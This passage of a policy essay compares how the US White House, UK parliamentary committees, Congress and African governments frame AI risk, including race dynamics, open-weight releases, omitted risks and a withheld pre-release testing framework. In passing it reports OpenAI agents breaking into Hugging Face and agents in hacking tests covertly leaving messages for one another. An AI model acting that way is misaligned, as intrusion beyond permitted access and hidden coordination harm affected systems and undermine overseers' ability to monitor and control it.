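Most of the wording belongs to the safety frame. The controls should "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models and prevent them from hacking into systems, as had happened at Hugging Face two months before. In the text, the threat is therefore the company's own model, and the company is responsible for protecting against it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

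Trump instead used the security frame when he spoke to reporters, describing criminals as the threat. He said that AI models would do good, and that when people used them badly, "we are going to nab them". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do it. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers from companies.

The administration's later appointments followed the same pattern. It put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a Super Intelligence Task Force. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had no place on the White House's AI task force. Experts told him that the group might struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure without CISA. An intelligence chief is a natural leader if the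 main worry is foreign spies, but power companies and hospitals worried about their computers would more naturally turn to CISA.

### The argument for racing

The administration's case is stronger than the phrase "no second place" suggests. It starts from the claim that other countries will build powerful AI whether or not America does. If American companies paused, the most advanced models would soon come from developers whom American auditors could not inspect. The leading country can also influence how others use the technology. If hospitals in Brazil and banks in Kenya run American models on American chips, they get American safeguards too. Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have lived if AI had helped find a treatment sooner.

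A related argument is that detailed rules written now could soon be out of date. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by a House task force. Companies can change a voluntary control in a week, while Congress might need years to change a law. Still, the accord says that "over time, it may make sense" to turn its steps into laws.

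Kratsios applied the same reasoning to international rules when he addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day Bengio spoke there. According to the Turkish state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı (2026), he rejected any "globalist" system for controlling superintelligence and saw no grounds for a pause. He wanted each country to make its own rules and learn to use the technology. He also described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses.

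Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had been calling for developers to slow down, and at the White House he said that AI had "very real risks". But he also accepted part of the view of AI as a competition, saying that everyone had to work together to "win safely".

Critics reply that racing is one of the main reasons AI is dangerous. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center blamed "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions by developers, and wanted legal liability and regulation. His view has some support in a New York Times report, cited by Duball, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in and that its executives had called for faster testing. If two countries each hurry because the other might, both will have incidents like this, and each can use the other's speed to justify its own.

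The comparison with the space race is also misleading. The United States won that race by landing astronauts on the Moon first, and nothing the Soviet Union did later could change that. AI has no such finish line. A company may lead for six months and then fall behind, and its customers can switch. "No second place" would make sense if the first country to build a particular system gained a permanent advantage over all others. Some people believe this about self-improving AI, but that is the kind of system Burnham fears nobody could control.

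Another weakness of the frame is that it seems to justify the same policy however large America's lead is. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," Trump said on 29 September. He also cited the lead as a reason not to work with China on the risks, though a large lead might leave time for more testing. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said, although the two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. A small lead would presumably have been a reason to hurry too. His defenders could answer that a lead is easy to lose, but they would then have to say how large it must be before a country can be cautious at all.

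The argument against a one-sided pause is strong, I think most readers would agree, but it does not count for much against compulsory audits.

All six companies have already promised to have audits. A law requiring audits would add some paperwork but barely slow a company that meant to keep its promise, and it would also bind any company that did not. The White House has announced no way to enforce the accord. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already committed to them.

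### A powerful model with open weights

Suppose an American company has built a model that finds software weaknesses as well as the best models do, and plans to publish its weights. Anyone could then download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it.

The safety concern is that once the company publishes the model, it can no longer correct every copy. If its engineers later discover that the model deceives users, they can publish a better version, but they cannot make anyone install it. The accord's internal controls would not help much either, because the company cannot monitor copies on other people's machines. But thousands of outside researchers could examine the weights and might find the deception sooner than the company's staff. A safety official would probably ask for thorough independent tests before publication, and for a delay if the results were unclear.

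A security official would worry about who downloads an American company's model. The company can close a criminal's account if he uses the model through its website, but it can't cut him off if he runs his own copy, which he can also retrain to stop refusing dangerous requests. Downloadable models also help defenders, since a hospital could use one to check its own software without sending confidential data to anyone. If a Chinese company has already published an equally capable model, keeping the American one secret does little to stop criminals.

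Competition with China can be a reason either to publish a model's weights or to withhold them. In the AI Action Plan, the White House argued that open models could become global standards in business and research and so have "geostrategic value". It wanted the leading ones to be American. By this reasoning, an American company should publish its model before a Chinese rival does. But Chinese developers could also download the model, study it and build on it, which would shorten the American lead. An official who cares more about keeping that lead than about spreading American AI might therefore withhold the weights.

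The plan leaves the decision to publish a model "fundamentally up to the developer", but also calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. It does not specify what should happen if a test finds such risks and the developer still wants to publish. EU law is somewhat clearer. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk, so the developer of a model this capable would still have to assess and reduce the danger.

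The company cannot withdraw the weights once it has published them, but it can still publish them next year if it waits. An official who is unsure which frame fits therefore has a good reason to wait. The competition frame gives that reason the least weight because it treats the year's delay as the danger.

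## How parliaments dispute the executive's account

British parliamentary committees have examined the government's account of AI risk several times since 2023. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee complained that the government was concentrating too much on extreme dangers.

### How a committee builds its account

A minister can give an opinion about AI without saying where it came from, but a select committee takes evidence mostly in public and footnotes its report to show which witness said what. Readers of the report can therefore check whether a reassuring claim about a product came from the company that sells it.

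Committees can also put one witness's claims to another. On 13 October 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned senior officials and the AI Security Institute.

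The members then have to agree on a text. Seats on a Commons committee roughly follow the parties' strength in the House, so the governing party usually has a majority. In August 2023, six of the science committee's 11 members were from Sunak's Conservatives, and in November 2026, seven of the business committee's 11 were from Burnham's Labour Party. These MPs could have voted down any criticism of their own government, but committees try to agree unanimously because ministers can easily dismiss a report that split the members along party lines. A published criticism therefore usually has the support of some of the prime minister's MPs, but its wording has to suit the more cautious among them.

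The government normally has two months to respond to a committee's recommendations. Committee members have a reason to look for faults in the government's account, since they would have little to recommend if they found none. They may conclude that the government is too alarmed about catastrophic AI risk or not alarmed enough.

### One challenge among twelve

*The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was published two months before the Bletchley summit. It set out twelve challenges for policymakers, with bias first, privacy second and the "existential challenge" last. The committee introduced the last challenge with the words "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life", but did not say whether its members agreed. It added that if such a threat was possible, governance had to protect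 national security.

The committee had heard from two researchers who took the danger seriously. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, believed such predictions could come true, though he also told MPs that AI was still "very far from human-level intelligence". His colleague Michael Cohen asked them to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone if pressed. He said countries would not race to reach it once they all understood what it did.

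That part of the report quoted two sceptics from MIT Technology Review newsletters, neither of whom had given their views to the committee. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, thought the subject took "the oxygen out of the room" for any other discussion. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven suggested that if something sounds like bad science fiction, "maybe it is". The MPs had been able to question Osborne and Cohen, but they had only a few printed sentences from the sceptics.

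The committee described AI calmly, writing that people should not see it as "something that creates sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". By contrast, Matt Clifford, a government adviser whom the committee quoted, had told an interviewer that within two years AI might pose threats that "could kill many humans".

The main complaint of the UK Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023 was that the government was too slow. In a white paper that March, ministers had set out five principles for AI and left existing regulators to apply them, without putting the principles into law. The committee feared that the European Union and the United States would set the international rules first, and it asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill". In May 2024 it published a final report with advice for whoever won the coming general election. According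 to the committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, members by then thought the government was right to regulate AI sector by sector.

### The Lords' objection

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses for *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), which appeared three months after the Bletchley Declaration. Unlike the declaration, the report gives separate forecasts for catastrophic and existential risk.

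The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's 2024 report on large language models used much the same threshold for catastrophic risk as the 2023 National Risk Register, more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. The committee wrote that such risks "are not likely within three years but cannot be ruled out", while concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". It said the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and needed to pay more attention to commercial opportunities and to existing dangers such as fraud and disinformation.

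The committee concluded that an existential disaster was almost certain not to happen within three years and "highly likely" not to happen within ten, partly because of what AI could not yet do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told members that language models could not make and carry out long-term plans, which they would probably need to do to overcome human resistance. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at Cohere, which develops such models, did not see a strong existential risk from them.

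The three-year forecast follows fairly well from this testimony. The ten-year forecast is harder to justify, because Russell also said he could not be certain researchers would need more than 20 years to fix the models' shortcomings. The wording is also unclear. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent. If the committee meant the phrase in that sense, it left at least a one in ten chance that AI would threaten human life worldwide within a decade. But it also called the risk a "remote chance", which means no more than 5 per cent on the same scale. Members presumably meant the lower figure.

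The Lords committee was less worried about extinction than ministers were, but it wanted stricter rules. It called it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few companies and recommended compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models. It also reported that Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had admitted that catastrophic AI risk, unlike pandemics, had no agreed warning signs. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of how a catastrophe might happen.

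Almost three years later, no AI disaster on that scale has struck Britain, so the forecast of no catastrophe has held up so far. One reason for the forecast was research the committee noted, suggesting that AI agents could not yet move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks. That reason no longer holds, because OpenAI's agents showed these abilities at Hugging Face in July 2026.

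### Peers quote the security services

Individual peers sounded more worried in 2026 than the Lords committee had in 2024. In a January debate, one peer spoke of "very real fears, expressed by the head of MI5 no less", that AI could get out of control (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). The peer proposed following the example of Mary Warnock, who led a review of the ethics and law of human fertilisation treatment in the early 1980s, by asking whether people should build a technology as well as whether they could.

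Westminster Brief, a website that carries parliamentary debates, has a similar exchange from the same month. A peer quoted a warning by MI5's director-general about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The peer also quoted the AI Security Institute on a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", and urged the government to discuss safety controls with other countries. The minister replied that the government took the institute's advice very seriously.

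MI5 and the institute are both part of the executive, so these peers were using the executive's own warnings to argue that it should do more. A minister would find it hard to call those warnings alarmist, but could still agree with them without committing to any action.

### Letters to the minister

On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, to ask what the Hugging Face break-in meant for Britain's safety framework and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate. She also asked how confident the government was that developers tested their models robustly before release, and whether it was considering new legal requirements. She did not say that voluntary commitments had failed, but if Narayan answered that they were still sufficient, he would have to defend them after the next incident.

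The rest of the letter was about Matt Clifford, whose warning the committee had quoted in 2023. He chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI, and was about to take a global lobbying job at Anthropic as well. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information. Clifford's new job shows that governments and AI companies recruit from the same small group, but not that his 2023 warning was wrong or insincere.

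Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, wrote to the minister about regulation on 16 September. The minister replied a week later that the government's overriding priority was "the safety and security of the British people" and that it was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026), but he did not commit to any of them.

Narayan had been more specific in a written answer that April, saying that regulators should deal with nearly all AI systems "at the point of use". If a hospital uses a chatbot to advise patients, for example, the health regulator checks how the hospital uses it. That may work for a hospital, but Britain's regulators of AI use would not have been checking OpenAI's prototype, which had no customers when it attacked Hugging Face.

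### Guardrails for growth

The business committee published its own report on 18 November, five weeks after it heard from the former employees. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), members wrote that the risks from misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks and other harms "may outpace our ability to understand, monitor and mitigate risk". They found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

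1. There is no definition of acceptable harms or of thresholds for risk.
2. The government has no legal right of access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to show that a model is safe before they release it.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
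8. There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to hold someone liable and get redress.
10. Whistleblowers lack protection.

The first gap makes several of the others harder to fill. For example, an official with the power to halt a model's deployment would need to know how much risk was too much. The fourth gap is the most relevant to the Hugging Face break-in and to companies that use AI to build their next models, because in both cases the danger arises before any model is released.

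The committee argued for all this on economic grounds. It cited OECD estimates that AI could raise British labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and calculated that growth at the top of that range would make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. To get these benefits, businesses and public services would have to adopt AI widely, but "this will not happen if AI is not trusted". The committee argued that recent incidents had damaged that trust, so Britain had to get better at managing the risks.

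This is an effective argument to put to a government that wants growth. The committee treated weak regulation as an obstacle to adopting AI, whereas the White House treated regulation itself as the obstacle. An MP who considers losing control of AI science fiction could still accept the committee's reasoning, which may have helped members of three parties agree.

But the argument depends on whether safety rules make people more willing to use AI, and it is a better reason for closing some of the ten gaps than others. Customers can lose trust only over things they hear about. If a company secretly used a poorly controlled model to train its successor, this could be very dangerous without making customers less willing to buy the company's chatbot, so the best reason to regulate that practice is the harm it might do.

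The committee was also more restrained than its chair. When it opened the inquiry in October, Byrne said that MPs had heard "whistleblower warnings about the catastrophic risks that lie ahead" and that officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when it would act. The summary of the November report does not contain the word "catastrophic". The other members have to accept the wording of a report, but not that of a chair's press release.

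### Reports and bills in Congress

American documents require more careful reading, because any member of Congress can introduce a bill and most bills never reach a vote. A bill is therefore good evidence of its sponsors' views but weak evidence of the views of Congress as a whole.

In May 2024, four US senators, two from each party, published a "roadmap" for AI policy after a series of forums with companies, researchers and campaigners. They wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI innovation. They treated artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, mainly as a subject for study, and asked the Senate's committees to define it better and assess its likelihood and the size of its risks.

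That December, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats published a report that recommended an incremental approach to regulation and found limited evidence for restricting open models. Less than two years later, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, called the report's principles obsolete.

Some bills in the US Congress express much more alarm than the executive's account. Under Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, the Department of Energy would test the most advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control. Developers who deployed a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause the development of advanced systems and outlaw both superintelligent AI and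 systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban on precursor traits would cover existing AI.

| Text | Who is behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Commons science committee, August 2023 | 11 MPs from three parties | Adopted committee report |
| Lords committee, February 2024 | 13 peers | Adopted committee report |
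| Senate roadmap, May 2024 | Four senators, two from each party | Published by the four; no Senate vote |
| House task force, December 2024 | 24 members, 12 from each party | Task force report; no House vote |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Introduced by one Republican and one Democrat | Bill |
| Onwurah's letter, September 2026 | A committee chair | Letter |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Introduced by an independent senator and a Democratic representative | Bill |
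| Commons business committee, November 2026 | 11 MPs from three parties | Adopted committee report |

The contrast between the two cautious American reports and the two drastic bills does not prove that Congress became more worried between 2024 and 2026. Two or three worried members could also have written a drastic bill in 2024. Reports by larger groups from both parties would be better evidence of a change.

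### Are parliaments more alarmed than governments?

The 2024 Lords report is the clearest evidence against the claim. The Senate roadmap also counts against it, because the four senators wanted to study a danger that companies already had to report on under President Biden's order of the previous October. In 2025 the positions were reversed, with Hawley and Blumenthal wanting compulsory tests for loss of control while the White House was asking which regulations it could remove.

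Some parliamentarians are alarmed about AI risks other than catastrophe. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights acknowledged in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that the government had taken important steps against some risks, especially to national security. But its members, drawn from both Houses, thought that ministers had focused on economic growth. They wanted action on discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. Their chair, Alex Sobel, said in the committee's press release that Britain was "unprepared to deal with" AI's consequences, "however potentially dire they may be", which could easily be mistaken for a warning about extinction if quoted alone.

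The best recent comparison is the exchange on 30 November 2026 between Byrne, an MP, and Burnham, the prime minister, since both were discussing the same danger. According to Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he told Burnham that some companies were beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham read out the AI Security Institute's more careful view, that it was highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. Byrne was the more alarmed in that exchange, but Burnham had come to announce a "line in the sand" and said that even the AI companies were becoming worried.

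British committees have disagreed with the government more consistently over rules than over the size of the danger. In 2023 MPs wanted a bill, in 2024 the Lords wanted compulsory tests, and in 2026 the business committee wanted legal powers over models that the government could examine only with the companies' permission. Committees can ask for such powers more easily than ministers can grant them, because committees do not have to draft the law, pay for inspectors or persuade American companies to keep offering their models in Britain.

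Byrne told Burnham that his four principles echoed many of those in the committee's report. The two sets overlap on reporting incidents and on independent checks. But Burnham proposed his for an international agreement, and none would give the British government the legal power to stop a company from deploying a model.

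## Which risks are left out

British parliamentary committees have repeatedly criticised ministers for neglecting some danger from AI. This criticism is easy to make because even a long report omits most of what could go wrong, and critics tend to notice when their own concerns are missing, such as job losses for a trade unionist or engineered viruses for a virologist. The criticism is fair only if it relies on a test that the document could have passed.

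### When a silence counts

A risk's absence from an official text counts as an omission if three things are true:

1. The risk falls within the document's stated purpose.
2. The authors knew about it.
3. Comparable bodies named it at the time.

Because of the first condition, risks outside a specialised text's subject do not count as omissions. Kendall and Jarvis, for example, had no reason to discuss unemployment when they wrote to business leaders about AI that finds weaknesses in computer systems.

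The second condition excludes hindsight. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers revealed that AI agents in separate hacking tests had been leaving messages for one another. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation*, this seems to have begun when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed, and the model tried to ask others for it. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention agents secretly helping each other in tests, but the delegates of 2023 can hardly have known that this would happen. Officials can claim ignorance, so the best evidence of what they knew is what they had already published, signed or heard in public.

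Under the third condition, a critic's private worry does not by itself create an official duty. Someone convinced that AI will cause a famine cannot accuse a government of hiding the danger if no other government or expert panel has raised it. But if every government ignores a real danger, none of them fails the test. The result also depends on which bodies count as comparable.

### Eight official texts

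The table shows which of eight risks each text names. A text counts as naming a risk only if it presents the risk as a danger, so the White House's heading "Winning the Race" does not count as a warning about racing. "Yes" means at least one passage names the risk, "no" means a search of the whole text found no such passage, and a blank cell means neither has been established.

| Text | Mass-casualty weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation | Concentration of power | Military use | Job loss | Racing between developers |
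|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Borderline | No | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | | | Yes | | | | Yes | |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | | | Yes | | | | | |
| China's framework, 2025 | | | Yes | | | | | |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | | No | Borderline | Only in markets | | | |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Yes | Yes | | | | | | |
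| September 2026 accord | | Yes | | | | | | |
| Burnham's statement, 2026 | | Yes | Yes | | | | | |

The first borderline cell concerns weapons. In the text published by the UK government, the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration say they are "especially concerned" about misuse and loss of control in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". Many readers in 2023 would have taken "biotechnology" to mean biological weapons, but the declaration does not mention any weapon, and someone could misuse biotechnology without making one. The cell for cyberattacks is a "yes" because misuse in cybersecurity is more or less what "cyberattack" means.

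Manipulation is the other borderline cell. The declaration mentions disinformation and AI's ability to "manipulate content or generate deceptive content", but not the manipulation of people. A faked video of a politician is covered. A chatbot that spends weeks persuading a lonely man to hand over his savings may not be, because it could do so without making a false statement.

The declaration covers more than catastrophe. Its third paragraph lists fairness, bias, privacy and data protection among issues that are "critically important". The four cells marked "no" are harder to defend, some more than others.

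The clearest omission from the Bletchley Declaration is racing between developers. Racing could cause the frontier risks the declaration addresses, and the British hosts had warned of a "race to the bottom" in a discussion paper a week earlier. That paper is weak evidence that governments recognized the risk, however, because it came from the host and carried a notice that it was not government policy. A strict reader would want a second government to have given the same warning.

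Whether the Bletchley Declaration should have covered job loss depends on how one reads its purpose. Two days before the summit, President Biden's executive order had warned against AI that might "cause harmful labor-force disruptions", but the declaration, which the United States endorsed, did not mention them. The signatories did acknowledge "significant risks" in areas of daily life including employment, which could cover anything from biased hiring to mass layoffs. But they limited their agenda for further work to frontier AI, and if that was the declaration's purpose, they could reasonably leave job loss to others.

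### Categories in Europe, America and China

Researchers have also compared more systematically which risks policies omit. For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a team from Stanford and nine other institutions read eight government policies and 16 company policies line by line and listed every risk mentioned. The team did this by hand because a language model might have invented some risks. It found 314 specific risks and grouped them into 45 broader categories.

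The EU and China each named 23 of the 45 categories. For the United States, the paper gives 16 in its main text and 20 in a caption. It also says the three shared seven categories but lists ten, including automated decisions, privacy violations and discrimination. The totals are therefore less reliable than the specific differences. Only China's rules mentioned disrupting the social order, and only the EU's mentioned AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of age, disability or poverty. Biden's order was the only one to mention harm to workers' rights and jobs, which was also missing from all the company policies.

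Given that last finding, a company that ignored harm to workers in 2024 looked ordinary compared with other companies but negligent compared with the American government.

Naming a risk may also commit a government to very little. Of the 23 risks counted for the EU, the AI Act attached mandatory requirements to just seven. Some of the 23 appear only in the recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's aims.

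The study is a useful record of mid-2024 but poor evidence about catastrophic risk. It looked for prohibited uses of AI, so it excluded company frameworks for handling models with dangerous abilities in biology or hacking. Counting categories also gives offensive language the same weight as warfare. China's 23 categories came from five documents, while America's came from a single executive order. A longer list is not always better, since telling companies to avoid some of the Chinese "risks", such as subverting state power, amounts to censorship, as the paper points out. Seven months after the study, President Trump revoked the American order, which was the only government text in the sample that mentioned lost jobs.

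### African governments

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined 35 speeches, press releases and other statements on AI from ten African states and the African Union, published between 2023 and 2026. They also read the African Union's AI strategy and national strategies (twelve according to the paper's introduction, thirteen according to its method and results). They decided the texts were too few and too varied to sort with software, so they read each one in full and rated its tone, its emphasis on development and its attention to safety.

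All the strategies got the top rating for emphasis on development. Nigeria's government connected AI with its hope of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's wanted the country to be the continent's AI hub. Attention to safety varied much more:

| Attention to safety | National strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
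| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Ethiopia's rating fell to "low" when Iluobe and Selvan looked at speeches and press releases. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, had said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." His government sounds less cautious in public than in its strategy.

When African governments did discuss risks, they mostly focused on disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks. The governments said little about "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology and the dangers of more capable frontier systems.

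The distinction between the two groups is sometimes unclear. Kenya's strategy warns about "platform power" and "data colonialism", which sound much like concentration of power and dependence on foreigners. Iluobe and Selvan mention both in their discussion of near-term risks, but another reader might have judged that Kenya said more about the risks left out. They do not report how often two people rating the same text would agree.

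Whether these silences count as omissions depends on the country. A national AI strategy is broad enough to include almost any AI risk, so it easily meets the first condition. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so their governments had known since 2023 that others feared "issues of control". The other seven states in the study did not endorse it, though their officials may have heard of the danger elsewhere. On the third condition, an African government that ignores loss of control is unusual compared with Britain but not with its neighbours. The study includes no texts from other continents, so it cannot show that African governments say less about such risks than, say, South American ones.

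Iluobe and Selvan offer several explanations. Governments short of money for hospitals and electricity may put distant dangers aside. Disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit existing laws. It is harder to say what a ministry in Accra should do about the concentration of power in California. Africa also plays little part in building or testing AI. It accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, according to a 2024 Financial Times article they cite, and only one African country belongs to the international network of safety institutes.

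They accept these explanations only in part. They argue that some of the harm is already happening. In Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated accounts stirred up ethnic tension. They also fear that African countries will soon be stuck with infrastructure and rules designed by others. This is a good reason for African governments to discuss dependence on foreign companies, which they can still reduce by choosing suppliers carefully. They have less reason to write at length about misaligned frontier models, which their regulators have little power to inspect.

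### Why officials leave risks out

The most innocent reason for leaving out a risk is that it falls outside an institution's remit. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so officials who help companies comply with it have no need to discuss autonomous weapons. But policymakers choose what a remit covers. When the British government decided in 2025 that its AI Security Institute would not focus on bias, it gave the institute's staff a good excuse for not discussing it, and responsibility for that omission lies with the minister.

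Diplomacy may also explain why the Bletchley declaration has no paragraph on military AI, but this is harder to judge. The signatories included the United States and China, the two largest military powers, and Ukraine and Israel, which were both at war that week. Some of the most important signatories might have refused to sign if the declaration had included such a paragraph. The paragraph would also have been inconvenient for governments that wanted to keep using the technology. Without the drafts, outsiders cannot tell which consideration mattered more, or whether anyone proposed such a paragraph.

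Commercial interest is a less innocent possible explanation for the omissions. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Khanal and colleagues on how large technology companies influence which issues policymakers treat as priorities. These companies have an obvious motive to steer officials away from the concentration of power, since they hold most of that power. This does not show that they caused a gap in any particular document. Some heads of AI companies have asked for more attention to catastrophic risk, and officials may overlook monopolies without being lobbied. A draft that lost a passage after companies had seen it would be good evidence of influence.

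Information sometimes disappears without a public explanation. On 5 May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that AI companies would hand over new models for security tests before release. The web page with the details then disappeared, and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters report published by ARY News. Visitors to the site could not tell whether the government had decided to hide the agreements or had lost the page in a careless redesign.

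### The unpublished American framework

In the summer of 2026, the White House withheld the entire text of a voluntary framework under which AI companies would let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. An executive order of 2 June had given officials 60 days to write it. The reviews concern the models' cybersecurity abilities, according to the Center for AI Safety.

The order explicitly classified the tests of cyber abilities and the threshold for deciding which models need them. As Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out, it did not classify the framework itself, and many observers expected to read it. On 3 August an official said that the framework was complete, but that officials had no duty to publish unclassified material, since being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

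According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), three people familiar with the discussions confirmed that the White House did not plan to publish its AI framework. Only participating companies would see the details. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended a meeting about the framework on 4 August. The word "baffling" comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

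The government gave its reasons three months later, and only because of a lawsuit. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would release none of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the reply, which identifies each record and gives the reason for withholding it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal, which came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

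| Records withheld | Main grounds |
|---|---|
| The framework itself, seven pages long | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential internal advice |
| A draft executive order from May, which the government cites for its legal authority | Confidential internal advice |
| 28 messages naming "trusted partners" with early access to a model | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential commercial information |

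There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. A company that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and a hacker could learn which techniques the government was not looking for. Thieves would know where to find a powerful hacking model if they had a list of the organisations with early access to it. The government also says it derived the list from customer records that companies supplied in confidence, and the companies might supply less next time if it broke that confidence.

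It is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework need protection. The government told Protect Democracy that unauthorised disclosure could do "grave damage to national security". In August, however, the official had argued that not everything unclassified needs publishing, which suggests that the framework was unclassified then. Officials may have classified it later, or the text may reveal the secret threshold. In the second case they could have removed that passage, but they maintain that no part of any record can reasonably be separated and released. Companies have seen the framework, but this proves little either way, because the government can share a sensitive document with a few people on condition that they keep it secret.

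Both left-wing and right-wing groups opposed the secrecy. On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions of the framework, but asked it to release the standards, requirements and structure. Their reasons had little to do with the tests themselves. They argued that small developers cannot prepare for rules that only their largest competitors have read, and that Congress, which was considering laws on frontier AI, needed to know what the administration was already doing.

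The organisation that coordinated the letter also compared AI companies to banks, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. It said a bank's outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation, even though they don't need the vault combination.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) adds the danger of favouritism. The group argues that the administration has used its regulatory powers to play companies off against each other, and that secret rules would make this easier. The framework is voluntary, but officials have other ways to keep a model off the market. In June they imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, which according to Forlini effectively stopped their sale until the company had worked with the government on security. If officials treated two similar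 models differently, nobody outside the process could check their decisions against the rules.

Secrecy also makes it impossible to check the framework for omissions. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, relied on leaks when it wrote in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the framework does not seem to address many core safety concerns. Leaks are weak evidence that something is missing, because the relevant passage may not have leaked. If the framework covers only cybersecurity, risks such as misaligned goals and biological weapons fall outside its purpose, and the fair question is why the White House made that purpose so narrow. Officials could let the public ask that question by publishing a list of the dangers they test for, without disclosing the tests themselves.

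## How official accounts represent expert disagreement

Most official accounts since 2023 mention that experts disagree, but they seldom make clear what the disagreement is about. An account may also leave out the experts who think AI will never escape human control, or those who expect it to do so soon.

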